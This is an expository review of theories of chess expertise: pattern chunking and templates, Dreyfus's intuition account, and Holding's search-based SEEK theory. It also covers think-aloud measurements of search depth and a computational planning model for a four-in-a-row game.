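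The result rules out the pure form of Holding's idea and removes his reason for cutting the estimate so much, but it does not show that 50,000 is the right number. Gobet and Simon themselves allowed that players might store some patterns by location and others by relation.

### From a pattern to a move

Chase and Simon connected remembering a position with playing it well by proposing that a chunk also works as the "if" part of a rule. If the pattern is on the board, the player considers a certain move or plan. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, give the example of an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. An opponent who recognises this pattern considers putting a knight on the square in front of the pawn, where no pawn can drive the knight away.

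Most legal moves never come to mind for a player who works this way, so the player does not have to consider and reject them. The 1962 procedure, by contrast, has to list White's checks and count Black's replies to each before it can choose one. Recognition also guides the search after the first move. Each imagined position contains new patterns, and these "will suggest new moves, and the search continues", as Chase and Simon put it in another 1973 paper, *The Mind's Eye in Chess*. Shannon's selective program would find the right move only if that move was among the few it kept. Chunks are a proposed explanation of how a player thinks of the right few.

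Learned patterns could also explain how a player comes to suspect a mate, which the 1962 procedure could not explain. A player who had learned attacking patterns like the one in Lasker's game might think of the queen sacrifice without first counting Black's replies. Chase and Simon found some evidence that Berliner knew such patterns. In the 14 middle-game and puzzle positions he rebuilt, they identified 18 strong attacks, most of them against a king. In 11 of these attacks, he placed at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk.

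The evidence that recognising a pattern brings a move to mind is weaker than the evidence that players remember in chunks. In one relevant experiment, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players positions with two mates, a familiar one and a shorter but unusual one. According to Gobet and Simon, players tended to choose the familiar mate, which makes sense if their moves came from stored patterns rather than a search for the shortest mate.

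Merim Bilalić and colleagues compared how players handled positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. Chassy and Gobet report that players recalled positions and solved problems better in their own openings, by about 200 Elo points, and that a grandmaster performed like a master outside them. A general ability to search would carry over from one opening to another, so the difference is hard to explain that way. But specialists also know plans and memorised lines, so the study is stronger evidence for the role of learned knowledge than for that of chunks in particular.

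In an experiment, Holding and Robert Reynolds showed semi-random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200. Stronger players recalled these positions no better than weaker ones, yet they still found better moves. This is evidence against the view that skill depends on recognising patterns, because the positions contained so few.

Gobet and Simon answered that a memory test covers only the starting position, whereas players can recognise patterns at every later position in the search. This reply is fair but incomplete, because after four plies at most a few pieces have moved or disappeared, and the rest of the board is as unfamiliar as before. Stronger players may still have recognised small tactical patterns among the pieces that moved. The experiment is consistent with that explanation, but also with stronger players being better at calculating or judging unfamiliar positions.

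### Small chunks, slow storage and templates

Holding also objected that chunks are too small to base a move on, because a group of two or three pieces, often pawns, gives little indication of what to do with the other twenty. Gobet and Simon replied that pawn structures guide a great deal of play, and that small groups are sometimes enough in tactical positions. But they accepted that the 1973 experiment had probably underestimated chunk size. It had tested only one master, who was not playing much at the time. Players had also picked up real pieces, often several at once, so the number they could hold in one hand could have limited the measured chunk size.

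In the experiment with mirror images, players moved pieces on a screen with a mouse. On ordinary game positions, the largest chunk averaged 11.2 pieces for masters, 7.4 for experts and 6.2 for class A players. On random positions, it was about four for all three groups. Masters and experts recalled similar numbers of chunks (4.0 and 4.3, counting only groups of two or more pieces), so the masters' advantage over experts in this experiment came from larger chunks, as Chase and Simon had originally expected.

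Another objection concerned how quickly players store information in long-term memory. Chase and Simon had assumed that players keep the chunks seen in a five-second look at a position in short-term memory, because learning takes about eight seconds per chunk. If so, giving players another task before they rebuild the position should make them forget most of what they saw. Several experimenters tried this and found that players forgot very little, so some of the information must reach long-term memory within seconds, as Gobet and Simon conceded.

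Template theory, their 1996 revision, says that chunks a player meets often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and open slots for details that vary, such as where a particular bishop stands or which of several familiar groups surrounds the king. A master who recognises a position from the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a well-known opening line, already knows the core and only has to fill in the slots, which takes seconds. The template can also lead the master to plans, typical moves and a partial evaluation, so it is more useful for choosing the next move than a small chunk of three pawns.

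Filling a slot is quick, but building a template is slow. Gobet and Simon suggest that it may take hours, and that masters have several thousand templates while class A players have few. This helps with a puzzle about practice time. At eight seconds each, a player could learn 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours, but Simon and Chase had estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours. A few thousand templates at an hour or two each would fill a good part of the difference. (So would forgetting, or learning which moves go with which patterns.)

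Templates account for both the large chunks and the rapid storage, but Gobet and Simon designed them to do so. The theory's new predictions have had mixed results. One was that a player's largest chunks would be smaller on mirror-image boards, because these boards should match fewer templates. The chunks shrank only from about 7.6 pieces to 7.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

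In another experiment, Saariluoma assembled boards from the quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its usual place. Players recalled these hybrids about as well as real positions, even though no single template could describe the whole board. Location-specific chunks explain that result well enough without templates. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* says that how experts gain their memory advantage is still debated.

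### The SEARCH model

Gobet built template theory into SEARCH, a computer model of how players choose a move, which he presented in 1997 in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. SEARCH uses patterns to generate moves at every position in the tree, including imagined ones. The model also assigns a time to each mental operation and simulates how the picture in the mind's eye blurs and fades.

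Templates help the search in three ways. They let the player store information quickly in long-term memory, so it doesn't all have to stay in mind. They let the player restore pieces that have become vague as the mental picture of the board fades. And they let the player search among types of position as well as individual moves, for instance by asking whether the game could be steered into a familiar and favorable structure.

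The model may also explain why de Groot found so little difference in search depth between stronger and weaker players. Knowing more patterns makes it easier to look further ahead, because good continuations come to mind automatically. But the player also evaluates the positions along the way better, and so has less reason to continue. In the simulations these effects partly cancelled, and stronger players searched only slightly deeper on average. De Groot's data fit this prediction, though he tested too few players to confirm it.

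SEARCH predicts that a player with 150,000 chunks, which Gobet took as roughly grandmaster level, generates 15 per cent of the moves considered through heuristics, 23 per cent through chunks and 62 per cent through templates. Learned patterns, meaning chunks and templates together, would therefore supply 85 per cent of a grandmaster's candidate moves. These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in players. A think-aloud protocol could hardly provide such a measurement, since it records which moves come to mind but only occasionally why.

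### What became of the 1962 theory

Simon's 1962 paper claimed that masters search selectively and offered a rule for selecting moves in one kind of position. Chunking theory keeps the claim but largely replaces the rule. Chase and Simon still described a master choosing a move as "engaged in a forward search through some kind of problem space", but they attributed the selectivity to learned patterns. In SEARCH, most moves come from these patterns. Heuristics still propose some moves, and could include a rule such as trying the check that leaves the fewest replies.

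The pattern view is a better theory of selection than the one Simon started with. The fewest-replies rule works only for mating attacks, whereas patterns can also suggest a knight move or a change in the pawn structure, and can help evaluate positions in which neither side is about to be mated. But patterns do not provide the guarantee that the 1962 procedure had, because a player who considers only familiar-looking replies can overlook an unusual defence. Players therefore still have to check forcing lines move by move.

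Simon also had to give memory a much larger role. A decade after denying that masters need prodigious memories, he credited them with tens of thousands of stored patterns. The two positions are compatible, because 50,000 chunks is about the number of words a college-educated person knows, and people learn those without prodigious memories. Chassy and Gobet estimated from 76,562 games played in 2008 that masters also know about 100,000 opening moves by heart. They call this knowledge "compiled search" because other players did the searching years earlier and a master only has to learn the results.

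De Groot's position A shows how incomplete the theory still is. A grandmaster might well know a pattern that suggests the winning bishop capture, which MATER could not find. But the recall experiments do not identify that pattern or explain why experts who had also studied chess for years had not learned it. Until someone can say in advance which patterns a player knows and which moves they suggest, the theory's supporters can attribute almost any good move to a learned pattern after the fact.

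## The view that masters see the right move without searching

In Chase and Simon's theory, learned patterns suggest moves and the player then looks ahead to check them. Some psychologists and philosophers have given looking ahead a much smaller part, arguing that a master grasps the position as a whole and knows from that what to play. In 1909 José Raúl Capablanca, a future world champion, won all 28 games of an exhibition in which he walked from board to board and moved within seconds. According to a story retold in Hayadan's *Studying mental processes in grandmaster chess players*, he described his play in a similar way, saying that he saw only one move ahead, but always the right one. The remark may be a legend, and beating dozens of amateurs does not require a grandmaster's best moves.

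### Gestalt insight

The idea owes much to Gestalt psychology, a school founded in Germany in the 1910s, which held that people perceive organised wholes rather than sums of separate parts. Its members used the word "insight" for a sudden reorganisation of a whole problem that makes the solution obvious. In a standard example from Max Wertheimer, one of the founders, a child who can find the area of a rectangle is asked for the area of a parallelogram. At some point the child sees that the triangle sticking out at one end would fill the gap at the other. The child now sees the parallelogram as a rectangle with a piece out of place, and already knows how to find a rectangle's area.

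Wertheimer opposed the associationists, who explained problem solving as trying one response after another and keeping those that worked. Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Wertheimer thought this account left out the most important part, grasping the problem's "deeper structure", which lets the solver see which steps are worth taking. A child who finds the right cut after twenty wrong ones has an answer but doesn't understand why it works.

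In Lasker's game, the insight would be to stop seeing the queen as a piece to protect and to see that White can force Black's king across the board. Giving up the queen is then the natural first step. On this view, the search the Simons describe begins after the real discovery and only confirms it.

### Zeroing in and counting out

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this view into an argument against Simon. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which hired Dreyfus through him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work (Brey 2001). Dreyfus complained that the 1962 chess paper mentioned but did not emphasise its restriction to continuous checks, and that it misleadingly implied that similar rules of thumb would explain how masters play the middle game.

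Dreyfus's main evidence was a think-aloud protocol that Newell and Simon had published themselves. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the enemy bishop retreats, he can give a queen check and win the rook. Dreyfus called this calculation "counting out", which is search in the ordinary sense. He called the noticing "zeroing in", in which the player's attention goes to a promising area before he has tried any moves there. A theory of search covers only what happens after that.

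Simon could answer that the player had already searched unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player should let it run until the best move occurs to him, rather than switch to slow, clumsy conscious search when he notices the rook. And if it is poor, it is hard to see what he gains by doing the same thing consciously.

Dreyfus argued instead that players use what William James called the fringes of consciousness. People who know a house see its front as thicker than a stage facade because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, he thought, cues from all over the board make one sector look weak or dangerous without the player considering any of them separately.

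Dreyfus has better examples than the rook. He thought the player could not have checked each enemy piece for defenders, because players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. But checking whether a piece is defended only requires inspecting the current position, so it adds nothing to the number of positions considered. A simple program can do it for all sixteen enemy pieces. Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT, accused Dreyfus of this kind of mistake in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could be carried out as a reason to believe that no algorithm would work.

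The objection has more force when there is no simple feature to look for. In 1955 Newell suggested that a chess program should occasionally look for queen sacrifices at random. Dreyfus answered that it should look for them in positions where a sacrifice is relevant. The 1962 procedure has the same gap, and Simon had no good answer in 1965. The chunking theory of 1973 in effect explained zeroing in. It avoids the dilemma because recognising a pattern is a different process from searching, with different strengths.

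Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, broadened the criticism. According to Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition*, he argued that people perceive situations and decide what to do by holistic processes, not by manipulating symbols, and that these processes depend on having a body and long experience of the world. He also held that a program relying on heuristic search could not reach expert level at a game as complex as chess, a prediction that chess machines have since refuted.

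### Expertise as intuition without rules

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later developed an account of how a player might come to zero in on good moves without searching. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates each of its five stages with chess in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*.

| Stage | How the player decides |
|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules that ignore context, such as trading whenever the captured pieces are worth more than the lost ones |
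| Advanced beginner | Recognises features that have no exact definition, such as a weakened king's side, and follows maxims about them |
| Competent (class A) | Chooses a plan, such as an attack on the king, and ignores whatever does not bear on it |
| Proficient (master) | Sees at once what the plan should be, then calculates how to carry it out |
| Expert (grandmaster) | Sees at once both the plan and the move |

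On this account, players need rules at first but later outgrow them. A novice who always trades for points will eventually fall for a sacrifice, and adding more rules does not solve this, because no one can list every kind of situation. Players get past competence by caring about their choices. They feel their mistakes "in the pit of the stomach" and replay them afterwards, which gradually replaces the rules with a direct sense of what to do in each situation. The Dreyfus brothers compared this skill to riding a bicycle, a kind of know-how that, in a phrase quoted in *Diagnosing intuition*, "cannot be reduced to 'knowing that'".

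Stuart Dreyfus concludes that an expert normally just does what works, without calculating, solving problems or even thinking. De Groot's grandmasters seem to contradict him, since on average they spent nearly ten minutes on position A and examined 35 positions. Dreyfus allows that experts do calculate in unfamiliar situations, and the players had never seen position A. But much of serious chess is also unfamiliar, because games usually leave known positions once the opening is over. And in the scheme he developed with his brother Hubert, only grandmasters see the move directly, while masters still have to work it out.

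Gobet and Chassy also point out that researchers have little evidence that skill develops in distinct stages. The same person can be skilled in one part of a field and less skilled in another, as with the grandmasters who played only at master level outside their own openings. The model also implies that knowledge becomes more concrete with experience, but physicists approach problems more abstractly than their students do.

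Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus never settled on a mechanism for how masters see the right move. They first speculated that the brain recognises patterns the way a hologram stores an image, but dropped the idea in the second edition of their book. They then considered neural networks, which Hubert had given up on by 1992. Their last candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. Hubert saw serious difficulties with that too, although Stuart was later more hopeful.

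### Julio Kaplan's games

The Dreyfus brothers carried out one test of this view. Julio Kaplan, an International Master, played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard about once per second. The sums were meant to keep his analytical mind busy so that he had to play by intuition. Stuart Dreyfus reports that Kaplan "more than held his own" and that his play remained fluid and coordinated. Dreyfus compares him to a politician who can greet familiar faces in a receiving line while doing arithmetic.

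A slightly stronger player should more than hold his own even if doing sums weakens his play somewhat. If Kaplan was 100 Elo points stronger than his opponent, he would expect to score 64 per cent without the sums. A score of 55 per cent would still put him ahead, but he would have played about 65 points below his normal strength. To detect such a loss, we would also need results from games the two men played without the sums, and Gobet and Chassy found too little detail in the brothers' book to tell how Kaplan's normal play compared. Stuart Dreyfus gives neither the score of the games nor the accuracy of the additions. If Kaplan let the sums slip at critical moments, he had some attention free for calculating moves.

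Controlled experiments provide evidence against the Dreyfus view. Trevor Robbins and colleagues asked players to choose moves in tactical positions while doing a second task that occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. The players chose substantially worse moves than they did without it. A defender of the Dreyfus view could say that Kaplan relied on strategic judgement, which tactical positions do not test. Gobet and Chassy think this is unlikely, because nearly every game between masters has moments when exact calculation decides the outcome.

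Even so, Kaplan played respectable chess while adding a number every second, which suggests that a master can find reasonable moves with very little calculation. Simon believed that too, and if recognition is quick and takes little attention, his theory also predicts that Kaplan would play fairly well.

### Simon's replies

Simon had answered the Gestalt psychologists before Dreyfus wrote. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, pointed out that psychologists used "insight" to mean either that a solution comes suddenly or that the solver grasps the structure of the problem, as shown by the absence of trial and error. They argued that neither kind of insight rules out search.

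Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the classic work of formal logic. One of its methods is to substitute new expressions for the letters in an axiom. Suppose it has the axiom "p implies (q or p)" and has to prove "r implies (r or r)". A blind program would try substitutions in a fixed order until one matched. The Logic Theorist works backwards from the goal. It compares the first letters, finds that p has to become r, and never tries anything else for p. It also attempts substitution only in theorems that resemble the goal, about a tenth of those it has stored.

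The program still proceeds by trial and error, but the structure of the problem determines which trials it makes. On this account, grasping the structure is a matter of degree, and a solver that grasps more of it makes fewer trials. The solution seems sudden to someone who sees only the finished proof, but not to someone who has the program print its intermediate steps and so sees the failed attempts as well. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell later compared the problem solver to a magician pulling a rabbit from a hat, whose audience can enjoy the mystery or ask how the rabbit got there.

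This shows that a lack of visible trial and error does not imply a lack of search, though, like the 1962 paper, it shows only a sufficient mechanism. Newell and colleagues did not see themselves as opponents of the Gestalt school, and thought their theory was closer to some Gestalt accounts than to associationism. Simon (1992) likewise wrote that the cognitive revolution had drawn liberally on Gestalt psychology.

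Dreyfus thought that the programmers had supplied the insight themselves. A later program by Newell, Shaw and Simon solved logic problems by planning. It ignored inessential changes to an expression and worked out the essential ones first. But the programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought this sorting was the step that took insight. The same criticism applies to MATER, because its designers supplied the fewest-replies rule. This is a fair criticism of the programs as theories of discovery. It matters less for a theory of how masters play, because a master can also learn a good rule from a teacher or a book.

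Simon also replied by explaining intuition as recognition. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says a major part of expertise is the ability to recognise very many specific cues and retrieve from memory what to do about them. In chess, these cues are the learned patterns described by the chunking theory.

Recognition explains a quick first impression more easily than it explains an insight that comes after long failure, because a master who knows the pattern might be expected to see it at once. Gobet and Chassy call rapid understanding "intuition" and a sudden discovery after a long search "insight". The delay may occur because the pattern is not yet on the board. It may appear only three plies into an imagined line, and the player then recognises it suddenly in the middle of ordinary trial and error.

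### Whole positions or stored parts

By this point, Simon and the Dreyfus brothers agreed that expert intuition is fast, fluid and perceptual, and that it takes years of practice. They disagreed about what the expert recognises. Simon thought it was a set of stored patterns, each linked to possible moves, while the brothers held that players store a position as "an unanalyzable whole", which no list of features or rules can capture.

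The Dreyfus brothers' view is closer to Simon's than it sounds. Stuart Dreyfus writes that the expert's brain gradually divides situations into ever finer classes, each with its own response, which is close to a description of Simon's discrimination net. He also cites an estimate that an expert player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. But most positions in a game are new, so a stored whole position is useful only if the player can tell that the new one resembles it. If the resemblance consists of shared groups of pieces, the brothers' theory becomes Simon's. To keep the theories distinct, they need another account of resemblance, which they have not given.

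The chunking theory had a gap. A position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and Chase and Simon gave no way of choosing among them. Gobet and Jansen's program CHUMP (1994) did. It learned from master games which moves go with which patterns, then chose a move by combining the suggestions from all the patterns in a position, giving more weight to moves that had often appeared with them. CHUMP could choose moves without any search, and did better in positions that called for general judgement than in tactical ones, but it played weakly overall. Gobet and Chassy attribute this to the lack of look-ahead, but a follower of Dreyfus could equally say that combining suggestions from separate parts of a position does not produce an understanding of the whole.

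Stronger players recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do. This supports the idea that they draw on stored parts of positions, because a random board has no meaningful whole to grasp. Eye movements are more ambiguous evidence. Masters shown a position for five seconds rest their eyes on each spot for about a quarter of a second, and Gobet and Chassy take this as a sign that masters build up their picture of the board piece by piece. But people also move their eyes around a face, which they may still remember as a whole.

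In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues tried to test the two theories directly. They showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, ranging from candidate masters to a player rated above 2800. The players judged who stood better on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black, and the researchers compared their answers with a chess program's. Candidate masters were off by 1.58 steps on average, masters by 1.52, players rated from 2400 to just under 2600 by 1.39 and world-class players by 1.17. Rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error between players.

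Stronger players clearly do take in more at a glance. But the seven verdicts were equally common, so a player who always answered "equal" would have been off by only 1.71 steps on average. The candidate masters barely improved on that, and the world's best players cut the error by about a third. After five seconds, even the best players had a useful impression of the position but could not judge it reliably.

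Chassy and colleagues tried to distinguish the theories by comparing positions averaging 16 pieces with positions averaging 25. They reasoned that a player who builds up a picture from parts should do worse on crowded boards, while one who grasps the whole at once should not. The average error was 1.31 steps on the simpler boards and 1.50 on the crowded ones, which they count as evidence against the Dreyfus view. This inference is shaky because crowded boards also offer more tactical possibilities, so the correct verdict may more often depend on a line several plies deep that neither kind of perception would reveal.

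Gobet and Chassy conclude that local mechanisms can produce holistic intuition in experts. In their version of template theory, small chunks combine into larger ones until a single template may cover most of the board. They also propose that chunks and templates become linked to emotions, so that a dangerous formation feels dangerous, though they had not yet built this into a program. Gobet helped devise template theory, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the theory does at least specify how the whole is assembled. De Groot thought recognition was not enough to explain intuition, and argued in 1986 that intuition also combines familiar elements into solutions the player has never seen.

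Gobet and Chassy criticize the Dreyfus brothers more sharply for neglecting search. Other philosophers have taken the opposite view, that even a player's intuitive moves are rational, in the sense that the player could justify them. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* rejects both views as too extreme and argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

A better test of whether players perceive the whole position or only parts of it would look at which moves come to mind. Researchers could use two versions of a position in which a familiar formation around the king suggests a standard sacrifice, with one distant piece placed differently in the second so that the sacrifice fails. If players recognise local patterns, they should think of the sacrifice equally often in both versions and need search to reject it in the second. If they grasp the whole position, they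 should think of it less often in the second. A large template might include the distant piece, which would make the two explanations harder to distinguish, so the researchers would first have to establish which patterns each player knew.

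## The view that stronger players search further, and the measurements that test it

Dennis Holding argued in *The Psychology of Chess Skill* (1985) and a 1992 article that strong players look further ahead than weak ones and judge the positions they reach more accurately. He thought chunking theory and the Dreyfus brothers' account, which both trace a master's better moves mainly to recognition, gave recognition too much weight. In his view, psychologists had dismissed search as a source of skill because de Groot tested too few players to detect a difference.

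### Search, evaluation and general knowledge

Holding called his theory SEEK, short for search, evaluation and knowledge. In this theory, a player looks ahead, judges the positions at the ends of the lines and chooses a move accordingly, much as a chess program does. Knowledge guides both the search and the evaluation. Holding meant general knowledge, such as opening lines, principles of strategy, common tactics and even whole games, rather than stored groups of pieces. A player who knows that rooks belong on open files can use that principle even when the board contains no familiar formation.

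Holding and H. D. Pfau found in 1985 that stronger players evaluate positions better, including positions they only imagine while looking ahead. Pfau and M. D. Murphy then tested players' verbal knowledge of chess with a questionnaire. The scores accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in playing strength, according to Chassy and Gobet, though only three of the players were masters or better. In a later online test, scores on fifteen multiple-choice questions accounted for 30 per cent. These results fit both SEEK and chunking theory, since both say that stronger players know more and evaluate better.

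Holding's main evidence against the recognition theory was an experiment he ran with Reynolds, in which stronger players recalled semi-random boards no better than weaker ones but found better moves on them. SEEK explains this easily, because general principles and careful calculation work even on an unfamiliar board. But no one in the experiment was stronger than an expert, so it can't show what separates experts from grandmasters, the two groups de Groot had compared.

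Holding also had players count backwards while choosing a move, to test whether chess thinking is partly verbal. As he recognised, counting backwards blocks inner speech but also occupies the central executive. The second task in Robbins's experiment also occupied the central executive. Gobet and Simon cite later experiments in which tasks that blocked only inner speech did not harm players' memory or choice of moves, whereas tasks that occupied the central executive or visual working memory did.

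Gobet and Simon's more serious complaint was that SEEK is too vague. Holding explained good play at speed chess by saying that masters quickly identify a goal and then search selectively around it. He did not say how they find the goal or select what to search, which is what chunks are supposed to explain. Nor did he specify how players store general knowledge or how long a step of search takes. SEEK does make one clear prediction, that stronger players should examine more positions and follow lines further than weaker players.

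### What de Groot's sample could detect

In 1981 Neil Charness, a psychologist who studied the effects of age and skill on chess, gave players rated from 1284 to 2004 ten minutes to choose a move in each position. Their average depth of search rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points, a figure that can be used to check Holding's complaint about de Groot.

If Charness's rate held at higher ratings, de Groot's grandmasters, who were perhaps 450 to 650 points stronger than his experts, should have searched between 1.1 and 1.6 plies deeper on average. De Groot gave no average depths, but Holding estimated them by dividing the number of positions each player visited by the number of times the player started a line. This gives 5.4 plies for the grandmasters and 4.8 for the experts, a difference of 0.6. With five players in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference is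 −1.0 to 2.2 plies.

Holding was right about the sample, because de Groot's results are compatible with both no difference in depth and the difference that Charness's rate predicts. This doesn't show that SEEK is true, and Charness suspected that depth stops rising at high levels of skill, possibly because strong players all come to search in much the same way.

How much work it takes to look half a ply further depends on how a player searches. A full-width program facing 35 moves at every position has to examine about six times as many positions. A player who follows one line at a time can increase the average depth by half a ply by adding one position to half of the lines. Depth could therefore rise with skill among human players while the total number of positions they examine hardly changes.

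### Measurements at the chessboard

Two later studies of players thinking aloud provided figures for stronger players. In 1990 Saariluoma gave players tactical positions with a ten-minute limit. Gobet gave de Groot's position A to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, with a thirty-minute limit. He counted a new episode each time a player started again from a base move, and calculated average depth as the mean length of the longest line in each episode.

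| Study | Players | Task | Positions visited | Average depth | Base moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot | 5 grandmasters | Position A | 35 | 5.4 plies | 4.2 |
| De Groot | 5 experts | Position A | 31 | 4.8 plies | 3.4 |
| Charness | Rated 1284 to 2004 | 10 minutes per position | – | +0.5 ply per 200 Elo points | – |
| Saariluoma | Masters, around 2200 | Tactical positions, 10 minutes | 52 | 5.1 moves | – |
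| Saariluoma | 1 international master, 1 grandmaster | Tactical positions, 10 minutes | 23 | 3.6 moves | – |
| Gobet | 12 masters | Position A, 30 minutes | 58 | 5.0 plies | 3.2 |
| Gobet | 12 experts | Position A, 30 minutes | 58 | 4.6 plies | 4.8 |
| Gobet | 12 class A players | Position A, 30 minutes | 57 | 3.7 plies | 6.5 |
| Gobet | 12 class B players | Position A, 30 minutes | 34 | 2.9 plies | 4.8 |

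(Gobet quotes Saariluoma's depths in moves, which may or may not mean plies, so they are safe to compare only with each other.)

Gobet collected his data in 1986, at the end of an experiment on how players react when feedback seems unrelated to what they do. The type of feedback made no difference to the measures of search. Every player had just taken a short computer lesson on positions with an isolated queen's pawn, and White has such a pawn in position A. The lesson could have made the groups more alike by giving them all the same hint about where to look, though Gobet judged from the players' comments that it had not changed how they thought.

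The results gave little support to SEEK's prediction about the number of positions. Masters, experts and class A players visited almost exactly the same number. Class B players visited fewer, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, because individuals varied from 4 positions (a class A player) to 177 (a master). Holding could still object that, with twelve players in a group and a spread that wide, the study could have missed masters searching 50% more positions than experts.

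The results supported the prediction about depth better. Average search depth rose by about 0.6 ply per 200 Elo points, close to Charness's figure. The sample overlapped with his but extended to 2450 Elo. The rise is clear only across the whole range, since masters searched significantly deeper than class B players but not significantly deeper than experts or class A players.

The longest line each player followed shows no such trend, averaging about nine plies for masters, experts and class A players, and six for class B players. A class A player followed the longest line, at 23 plies, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet's explanation is that the class A player could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he went on until he arrived at an endgame simple enough to understand. A player who can evaluate a position at ply nine has no reason to go on to ply 23.

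Masters searched deeper without searching more because they considered fewer base moves. Dividing the average number of positions by the average number of base moves gives 18 positions per base move for masters, 12 for experts, 9 for class A players and 7 for class B players. Masters searched about as much as class A players but considered half as many base moves. Holding's theory, which emphasises the quantity of search, gives no reason to expect this difference. Chunking theory does, because a player whose patterns suggest good moves early has less need to try others.

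### Does the extra depth produce better moves?

If stronger players choose better moves because they search deeper, then depth should predict the quality of the move. It did so modestly in Gobet's data, where average depth accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in quality and Elo rating for 29 per cent. After Gobet allowed for average depth, maximum depth and number of positions, rating still accounted for 18 per cent. He concluded that search alone does not explain why stronger players choose better moves, and that pattern recognition probably explains much of the rest.

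His data support the first conclusion better than the second. The experiment did not measure pattern recognition, so the remaining 18 per cent could come from any other advantage of stronger players, including the better evaluation that Holding also emphasised. Some of it could even come from search, because a transcript of one player thinking about one position is only a rough measure of that player's search, and controlling for a rough measure removes only part of search's effect.

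The comparison between masters and experts is harder for Holding to explain. The masters' moves averaged 4.6 on Gobet's scale from 0 to 5, and the experts' averaged 3.3. The two groups visited the same number of positions, and their average depths differed by less than half a ply. The gap in move quality was not statistically significant on its own, but it repeats de Groot's result at a slightly lower level, with the stronger group choosing better moves after searching about as much.

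### Harder positions

Position A may be too easy to make masters search hard. De Groot's analysis shows that a player who knows enough to judge the final positions can establish White's winning advantage by looking at most nine plies ahead in any line. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore gave players complex positions. Search depth, search speed and the number of positions visited all rose strongly with skill. In strong masters these measures were much higher than in earlier studies, sometimes ten times higher. For comparison, Gobet's masters visited 58 positions.

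To check whether their players relied on calculation more than most, Campitelli and Gobet also tested the players' memory for positions, their reaction times and their choice of moves within ten seconds. The players performed like those in earlier studies, and as theories of pattern recognition predict. Masters who recognise patterns as well as other masters also seem to calculate at length when a position requires it. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential".

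In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli used de Groot's method with a stronger sample than Gobet's. Six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players thought aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still judged that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

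Faster search does not favor either theory. Holding would expect strong players to be better at searching, and the chunking theory holds that they save time because moves come to mind without effort. But the higher speeds cast doubt on Gobet's suggestion that people might be unable to process positions much faster than eight per minute, a rate only two of his 48 players had exceeded. Position A, or the effort of describing every move aloud, now seems to be at least part of the reason so few of them did.

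### Measuring depth without asking the player

All these studies of chess count what players say. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to infer search depth from the moves people play. They used a larger version of noughts and crosses instead of chess, because nobody has a model that predicts individual players' chess moves well enough. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is still going on, too many for anyone to search completely in their head.

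The model evaluates a position by counting features. These are two connected pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row, together with how close the pieces are to the centre. Two or three pieces count only if there is still room to complete the four. The model multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results for Black and subtracts White's. It then searches in the following way:

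1. Start from the current position and follow the line that looks best for both sides so far, to its end.
2. Generate every legal move there and evaluate each resulting position.
3. Drop every move whose value is worse than the best move's by more than a fixed threshold.
4. Pass the new values back up the line by the minimax rule, and start again from step 1.

After each round the model stops with a fixed probability, or as soon as it has worked out the result of the game. Then it plays the move with the highest value.

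Step 3 is the pruning rule. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the moves have values of 5.2, 4.8, 3.5 and 1.0. The model keeps the first three and permanently discards the fourth. If the values were 9.0, 4.8, 3.5 and 1.0, it would keep only the first. The rule prunes heavily when one move stands out and lightly when several look similar, whereas Shannon's imagined program always keeps three. The model also prunes the opponent's replies, unlike the Simons' mating procedure, so it can miss a good defence.

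Van Opheusden and colleagues also built human-like errors into their model. Before each search, the model randomly drops some features at particular places on the board, and it adds random noise to every evaluation. Because it prunes moves before checking whether anyone has won, it can discard an immediate win when the features that mark it have been dropped. People also miss immediate wins, and in recordings of eye movements, players who did so had usually not looked at the winning square at all.

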